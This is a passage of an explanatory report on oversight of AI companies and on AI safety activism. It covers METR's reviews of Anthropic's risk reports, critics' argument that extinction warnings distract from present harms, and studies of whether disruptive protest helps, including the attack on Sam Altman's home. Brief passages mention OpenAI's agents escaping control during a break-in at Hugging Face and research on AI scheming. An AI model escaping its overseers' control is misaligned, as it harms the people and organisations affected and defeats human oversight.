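Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align them. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes the low rating less reassuring, since the next model may not have the same limits.

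The withheld material included examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot see the examples, but they now know that the published version was too flattering on this point, which nobody could have told them from public documents alone.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto can lead reviewers to soften findings to get them published, but there is little sign of that here.

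METR got much deeper access for its second review, published on 5 November, which covered AI that automates AI research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

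This time Anthropic redacted a great deal. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a serious one for anyone who wants AI to slow down. METR had at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

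METR's reviews have had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR issued two versions of its review of an earlier risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text after the first (METR, 2026). There is less evidence that METR has changed how Anthropic trains its models, which is harder than changing a report.

### Independence, depth and the power to compel change

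The Midas Project relies on what AI companies publish, which it can read without their permission, so no company can cut it off. But it misses whatever the companies keep private. For example, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the automatic filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding it.

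The Future of Life Institute can also publish without the companies' approval, though it relies on them to answer its survey. It campaigns for a ban on the superintelligence that several of these companies want to build, so a company with a poor grade can call the Index biased. Using an outside panel weakens that complaint, but the institute still designs the Index.

METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Its critics worry more about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any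 authority it grants METR.

In its October review, METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR would go easy on the company. The concern about METR's authority remains. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026), Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but that access still depends on company policy.

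More access would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors can check a bank's capital against a legal minimum, but METR has to judge an argument about a danger without an agreed way to measure it.

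None of these groups can order a company to do anything. The Midas Project's accusation could still lead to a fine, because a state law makes OpenAI's plan enforceable. METR's reviews are better informed but do not oblige anyone to act. If legislators gave METR's findings legal consequences, an evaluator's access would matter more, but companies would also have more reason to limit that access while it remained voluntary.

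In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. The companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, the kind of arrangement that some evaluators opposed in an open letter.

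## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

The AI Safety Index grades companies on current harms as well as existential safety. Many researchers who study present harms doubt that campaigners can address both adequately. They think talk of extinction takes up attention, money and legislators' time that should go to people AI already harms.

### DAIR's reply to the pause letter

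Timnit Gebru and her listed co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" argued on 31 March 2023, a few days after the pause letter came out, that such warnings draw attention from present harms. They agreed with several of the letter's requests, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds overshadowed these requests (DAIR, 2023).

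Critics wrote that the open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4 ignored harm already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few people's hands. This criticism was too harsh, because the letter included questions about propaganda and job losses and called for legal liability. But the halt itself would not have raised content moderators' pay or removed existing deepfakes.

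DAIR also objected to the letter's language. People who hear that a chatbot has a powerful mind may trust its answers too much, and may blame the machine when something goes wrong. DAIR wanted developers to be held responsible instead, and called for laws that would make them disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products' output. It also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

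### The TESCREAL paper

DAIR's reply blamed the letter on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended this criticism in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined it while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

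Longtermism worries critics because it can rank a tiny cut in extinction risk above almost any harm to a minority alive today. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' racism and contempt for poor and disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say its members use the language of safety to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a cruder complaint that elites dwell on extinction because hardly anything less would hurt them.

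Gebru and Torres also have an explanation for why people who fear AI keep building it. As Silva (2026) retells it in *Whose Safety?*, believers expect the technology to bring either paradise or the end of humanity, and the fear makes them want to build it first. This explanation fits the leading companies fairly well, since their heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI.

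In the paper's abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, whereas engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose. This argument is unrelated to eugenics. The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar conclusion about evaluations of general-purpose models. If Gebru and Torres are right about this, companies should not build AGI at all, which is also what Stop AI demands.

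### Where a fear comes from

Even if their history is right, the danger could still be real, because a claim with disreputable origins can be true. People can also fear extinction without accepting longtermism. Evan Hubinger, who heads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Irreplaceable quotes him on its website. A 10% chance means about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. The important question is whether his estimate is anywhere near right, which can't be determined from the history of eugenics.

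Who makes a claim matters more when listeners cannot check it themselves. ControlAI asks MPs to take Nobel laureates and company heads seriously, so it is fair to ask what these people want and whom they overlook. Some of them do rank extinction above present harms, as critics say. Silva reports that when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

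The suspicion that extinction warnings are advertising is also less persuasive now than it was in 2023. A company head who warns that his product might end the world is telling investors how powerful it is. But Jacob Coxon had nothing to sell when he left Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive now asks the whole industry to slow down.

*Big bang, low bar* disputes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday, and quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The claim that the danger is imaginary is now out of date. The break-in at Hugging Face was very far from extinction, but OpenAI lost control of its agents, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

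Present harms and extinction risks are also harder to separate because the same race produces both underpaid moderators and agents that escape. Companies hurry to beat their rivals, and nobody outside can make them stop. DAIR's reply described the race as a set of profit-driven decisions that corporations could make differently under regulation, and PauseAI's leaders believe much the same.

### Four supposed effects

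Critics could be wrong about the risk of extinction but right that warnings about it draw attention from present harms, or the reverse. The claim about attention is one of cause and effect, so testing it requires comparing the attention present harms received with what they would have received without the warnings.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into four supposed effects:

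- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- company executives who dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians who write laws for future systems and neglect present ones

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these claims. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the fear of extinction and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence, though oil and tobacco companies usually played down their risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

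Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in its conclusion. The paper's explanation of the investment boom is still plausible. But philosophers can only show that the critics have not proved their case, and measuring how the warnings affect attention requires experiments and counts.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

The most direct test of public opinion is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Three groups each read five headlines with opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's described its benefits. A control group read none. The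 researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

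| Study | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability of causing them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
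| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, and the researchers adjusted it because they ran many tests. Only the first result is clearly more than chance. It contradicts the critics, because reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The larger third study did not clearly confirm this result.

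Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study. However, half the participants in the second study were British and all those in the third were American, so the third study does not rule out an effect in Britain.

In the third study, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

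These experiments make it hard to argue that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about competition for scarce resources, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while an editor has one front page and a minister may get time for only one bill. Reading five headlines once is also different from hearing the same warning for three years. The participants came from a paid online panel and answered two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

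### What newspapers print

Extinction did not take up a large share of Swedish newspaper opinion writing about AI, which suggests that it had not pushed other subjects out. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles published up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about concrete, short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as having no central argument about risk. Articles on short-term risks also increased more after ChatGPT's release.

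The sample is small enough for one writer to affect the results. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Politicians, representatives of non-profits and computer scientists based at universities wrote none of them.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a much larger sample of 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI. The sample excludes paywalled articles.

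Neither study can show how much more the papers would have written about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. But extinction takes up so little of the coverage that it cannot have displaced much else.

### Researchers who ignore each other

Silva checked whether the growth of AI safety research had reduced research on ethics, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by subject. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, which stayed at about 5 to 7%. Because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics' share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

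Most of the new safety papers have little to do with extinction. Nearly three-quarters are about how models work inside, how to make them misbehave in tests, or how to train them to behave well. Only 28 of 2,182 deal with scheming by models, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or keeping control of a hostile system. The true number is higher, because safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts, but research on extinction still accounts for less than half of the growth in safety papers.

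Silva's main complaint is that safety researchers rarely consider who gets hurt. In the study, 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the model's instructions defined research on such harm as ethics.

Several studies found that safety measures such as filters for toxic language, and some training meant to align models, disadvantage speakers of African American English. All of these studies were published as ethics papers, so an engineer who reads only safety research could easily miss a fault in the filter she is building.

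Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety as a field, while 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics. They then used a language model to score how seriously each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

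Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack. The classification is rough. The researchers' scores for a sample at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons, but by then their scores were not really independent.

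Papers that combine AI safety and AI ethics often address whose values an AI model should follow. Safety researchers have methods for teaching a model people's preferences, and ethics researchers have spent years asking whose preferences it should learn. Researchers in both fields also worry about systems that nobody can explain and tests that measure the wrong thing.

Safety and ethics specialists are also separated in co-authorship, though less so. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 16.9% of possible pairs of one safety and one ethics specialist were connected by a chain of at most five shared papers, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random.

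Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. This is less alarming given that the figure is still 53% when the camp labels are shuffled, since a few prolific authors connect most people in any field.

These studies show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers each miss things the other group already knows. They do not show that safety research took anything from ethics research, because both groups can grow while ignoring each other.

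### Money and legislators' time

The evidence is thinnest on money and lawmaking, where a distraction would do the most damage. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, because California adopted Senate Bill 53, a law on catastrophic risk, the following year. But nobody has shown that legislators neglected a bill on discrimination in order to pass SB 53.

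Companies' own safety plans give the critics better support. Most require a company to act if its model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape control. Silva notes that most have no such requirement for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer therefore risks a fine for breaking a promise about weapons but may have made no comparable promise about biased decisions. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, though it was not written with these models in mind.

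Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. These organisations might still have received more if they had not been competing with groups focused on extinction, but a donor whose main fear is extinction might never have given to a group that studies content moderators' wages.

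The claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms has little support as an account of public opinion. Nobody appears to have tested it as an account of budgets and parliamentary time, which would require tracking grants by subject before and after 2023 and counting the hours that legislative committees spent on each kind of bill.

### Marching together and apart

Campaigners have cooperated more easily than researchers have. At the joint London march of February 2026, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down, Transformer reported.

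The speeches had little in common. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, barely mentioned AI. Irina Tavera of PauseAI compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for global cooperation. The mixture put off at least one first-time marcher, who had come out of concern about extinction but heard mostly attacks on large technology companies.

Autonomous weapons may be the best subject for a joint campaign. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that they were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. These weapons worry both people who fear machines beyond human control and people who object to technology companies' work with armies.

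By the autumn PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching separately. PauseAI marched on 21 November to demand a treaty, and Pull the Plug marched on 5 December with demands that included local limits on data centres. PauseAI may have drawn about three times as many people as the joint march had at its peak, but Coxon's resignation had brought in many recruits in between, so the turnout doesn't prove that campaigners do better apart. Marching separately gave PauseAI a clearer message, but it lets a minister satisfy one group and ignore the other.

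In the United States, several groups focused on extinction joined a broad coalition for the October walkout. Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and David Krueger's Evitable partnered with National Nurses United, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the women's group UltraViolet.

Irreplaceable opened its appeal with warnings from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other insiders, then accused AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. DAIR had feared in 2023 that talk of dangerous digital minds would let companies escape blame, but Irreplaceable's organisers treated such talk as an admission of guilt.

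DAIR, the AI Now Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI US, the groups that argue most about distraction, were not on the list of partners. The walkout therefore shows that nurses and climate activists will campaign beside people who fear extinction, but not that the leading critics of extinction warnings will.

### Is safe advanced AI worth having?

People in both camps want binding law instead of company promises, more disclosure, and developers who pay for the damage they cause. DAIR's reply to the pause letter approvingly quoted its line that nobody should leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either.

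ControlAI and DAIR still disagree about how capable AI is, and an MP who hears from both in the same week may well decide to wait before acting. But a model that can break into a computer may still be unfit to decide who gets a welfare payment, so the MP could reasonably act on both warnings.

People disagree within each camp, as well as between camps, about whether safe advanced AI would be worth having. PauseAI would accept superintelligence if scientists learned to make it safe, Stop AI would never accept it, and Pull the Plug would leave the choice to a citizens' assembly. Gebru and Torres would object to the goal even if the engineering worked, because a perfectly obedient system could still concentrate power in its owners' hands.

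This disagreement has not mattered much so far, because no company can show that such a system would be safe. If one ever could, PauseAI would have most of what it asks for, but the picture-book illustrators who marched with it in February would still have reason to protest. They told Transformer that AI was copying their work and replacing them.

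## Whether disruptive protest helps or harms the cause

Pull the Plug's members interrupt industry dinners partly to make executives uncomfortable. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thinks such direct action sets back everyone who wants AI to slow down, because he expects it to provoke "an immune response" from society. AI companies could then call the protesters criminals and turn the public against the whole movement, he says in the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted.

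Defenders of disruption say it wins attention that a lawful march rarely gets and helps moderate groups. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a website for activists, argues that when people see Just Stop Oil blocking British roads, Friends of the Earth looks reasonable by comparison. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The same article admits that disruption can go wrong. Extinction Rebellion once stopped trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class area, and videos showed people dragging the activists off.

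Nobody appears to have published a study of how disruptive AI protests affect public opinion. The evidence comes from protests for other causes, mostly climate change.

### What extreme tactics cost the protesters

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which Americans read about protests of varying severity. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the more extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Readers thought the tactics immoral, so they felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

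Disruptive protest can reduce support even among people who agree with the protesters. Conservatives who read about activists blocking the entrance of an abortion clinic became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Stop AI used a very similar tactic at OpenAI's front door.

The researchers also questioned 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally expected these tactics to increase public support. If AI protesters share that belief, they probably misjudge how the public will see them.

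### Do radicals help moderates?

Two of the same researchers and a colleague later tested the radical flank effect directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). They had 1,116 people read about the animal rights movement and 1,656 about the climate movement. Participants first read about one group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a second, peaceful group, whose description was the same for everyone.

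In the first experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked meat producers' offices, poured animals' blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the second, its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives average ratings.

| Movement | What people rated | Scale | First group peaceful | First group radical |
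|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Support for the first group | 7 points | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights | Support for the second, peaceful group | 7 points | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate | Support for the second, peaceful group | 100 points | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate | Willingness to act for the second group | 100 points | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Climate | How radical the second group's tactics seemed | 100 points | 19.1 | 14.9 |

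The peaceful group gained a little support from the presence of a radical group. In the animal rights experiment, this gain was about a quarter of the support the radical group lost. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policies or made people less willing to cut down on meat.

Only tactics had a consistent effect. A group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year made the other climate group more popular only if it also threw stones. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does not make PauseAI more popular, but padlocking OpenAI's door might.

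The design of these experiments probably favours the case for radical tactics, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which invites comparison. A newspaper reader might read about a blockade in February and a lawful march in November, and remember only that people who protest against AI break the law.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read made-up newspaper articles about two protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British dispute over sustainable food at a university, but in an American dispute over fracking it instead lowered support for the radicals.

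### A week on the M25

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members spent five days climbing the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to block it. Ostarek and colleagues studied the effect for Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. The polling firm YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and after the protests.

Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007), but not of climate policies. If anything, they were slightly less supportive of those policies, though chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.19).

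The United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and news about it might have improved the standing of any environmental charity. Social Change Lab replies that such news should also have increased support for climate policies among the same people, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support. This is fair, but the survey also named both organisations to every respondent. Like the experiments, it may have prompted a comparison that few people would have made on their own.

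German evidence suggests that any benefit is brief and depends on people's politics. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They tested whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches.

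Every ten additional articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days were associated with 7% higher odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future on left-leaning news sites, and with 5% lower odds on right-leaning sites. Neither association lasted, and over longer periods left-leaning commenters' views of Fridays for Future improved more slowly after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

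People who comment on news sites are unusually partisan, so the public as a whole is probably less divided. But a split of this kind would harm campaigners against superintelligence, who have worked to recruit both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Unlike climate groups, which had already lost much of the right, AI campaigners still have supporters in every party, and they could lose that advantage if they use a tactic that pleases one side and repels the other.

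### Attention, sympathy and policy

Many of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A driver delayed by a Just Stop Oil protest on the M25 might hear of the group for the first time, dislike it, think better of Friends of the Earth and keep the same opinion about oil drilling.

The results on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. Feinberg and colleagues found that it fell, and Simpson and colleagues found no change. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a study of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but not from climate action. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, an American experiment on protests by scientists, found that civil disobedience made the activists less popular than a legal march did, but did not change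 support for their demand to stop new drilling.

Researcher Clara Vandeweerdt found that disruptive protests caused a small backlash against the protesters' specific demands. People who saw activists block a road to protest against new motorways became more likely to want the motorways (University of Copenhagen, 2025). But coverage of disruptive protests also made people rank climate change as a more important problem. An AI protest could similarly make people more worried about AI but less keen on the ban that the protesters want.

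Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign shows that a protest group can be well known without being understood or liked, even when most people care about its issue. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a small survey of 250 people in which 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas licences. In a separate survey, 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, while 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue.

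Newspapers helped cause the confusion. In a sample of articles from April 2022, the great majority quoted activists. By June 2023 that share had roughly halved, and reporters were quoting angry members of the public and politicians instead. Pull the Plug has already had a similar problem. The Croatian report on its Nvidia protest said the group wanted to ban AI.

Berglund and colleagues conclude that the protests did not turn the public or policymakers against cutting carbon emissions. Opinion did move towards new drilling for a time in the summer of 2023, when ministers were using Just Stop Oil to discredit Labour's plan to stop issuing licences. One minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to what the government said, especially about energy from Russia, rather than to the protesters.

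Fournes fears that a blockade gives AI companies something to use against campaigners, as Just Stop Oil's protests did for ministers. Ministers also cited those protests to justify stricter laws, and in 2024 courts sentenced five of the group's activists to four or five years in prison. His prediction was right about punishment and about opponents exploiting the protests. It was wrong, or at least premature, about lasting damage to the policy, because support for a ban on new licences had recovered by February 2025 and the Labour government kept its ban.

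### The campaign against genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified crops used disruptive protest in the late 1990s and won. Some blocked ships and occupied the offices of Monsanto, one of the dominant sellers of modified seeds. Others destroyed trial crops, often in secret. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the technology rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Supermarkets took modified food off their shelves, and in 1999 European governments stopped approving new modified crops for several years.

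It is hard to say how much of this the disruption caused. Mad cow disease had frightened people about food in 1996, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines the following year, though neither involved modified crops. The campaigners also had Green allies in several governments, and lawful pressure on supermarkets probably did as much as the raids on fields.

The raids did make crop trials more expensive, whereas Stop AI's blockades have not done the same to AI development. Guarding a single British wheat trial cost an additional £180,000, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Wheat fields are easy to enter, but AI companies train their models in guarded data centres, often far from the offices that protesters block. The companies also spend so much on each model that a larger security bill would hardly matter.

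Shoppers also gave up very little by avoiding modified food, which was at best slightly cheaper, whereas people who use a chatbot every day would notice if its next version never came. A European country could keep a crop out of its own fields, but a country that stops training AI models may find that its citizens use foreign ones. Campaigners who want a moratorium can therefore take more encouragement from the comparison than those who want to block doors. It suggests that public opinion can change within three years, particularly after a fright, and there was a fright about AI in the summer of 2026.

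### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence belongs in a separate category from sitting in front of a door, although opponents of both sometimes treat them alike.

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The bomb hit a security gate, and guards put out the fire, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had a jug of kerosene when police arrested him there. Neither incident injured anyone.

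The suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home had written a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that contained threats against Altman and other AI executives. According to the authorities, he wrote in it that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example (The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*).

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which together carry 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over the explosive and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and the judge ordered an evaluation, as AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports.

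In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be his accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

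PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had little contact with either group. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's Discord server that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's public forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI told Goldman that someone answered with a firm yes and that Moreno-Gama then stopped posting, months before the attack.

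Simpson and colleagues found that even stone-throwing by a radical group made a moderate group more popular, but this doesn't show that an attack like the one on Altman's home helps peaceful campaigners, because their participants had no reason to think the two groups were connected. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters immediately asked PauseAI about its connection with the suspect, and its name appeared in headlines about a firebomb. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade people that radicals and moderates belong together. That is easier when the groups have names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI.

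### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious followers, and she criticises Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. She accuses Elmore of "raising the stakes about doom", but not of advocating violence. She sees the lockdown of OpenAI's offices over Sam Kirchner as an earlier warning sign.

Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher, distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want to regulate or pause it. He cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In his account, they objected to how employers introduced the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. By October, he thought more anti-AI violence was quite likely if governments kept ignoring demands for accountability.

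Moreno-Gama's writings fit Weiss-Blatt's account, because he gave extinction as his reason. Other attacks fit it less well. In the same month, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres. Far-left and anarchist groups angry about the climate as well as AI have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany, and vandals in Montreal smashed an AI institute's windows and wrote "burn the data centers". People would still have these other motives if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction.

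The warnings also come from people other than campaigners. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and after the attack he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". People who sincerely believe that a technology may kill everyone can hardly be expected to stay silent, and politicians could not weigh the danger if they did. Weiss-Blatt's argument is more persuasive about tone. A group can say that the risk is serious without telling a frightened 20-year-old that there is only a year or two left. Stop AI's own adviser recognised this after Kirchner disappeared.

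Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama is a poor example of this, because he had found two non-violent groups and, according to his lawyer, had publicly argued for peaceful measures. Stop AI's moderator was right to refuse any discussion of violence, but the refusal also meant that nobody on the forum heard from Moreno-Gama again. A volunteer moderator cannot tell from one question whether a newcomer is a would-be attacker or just awkward.

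### From climate protest to AI protest

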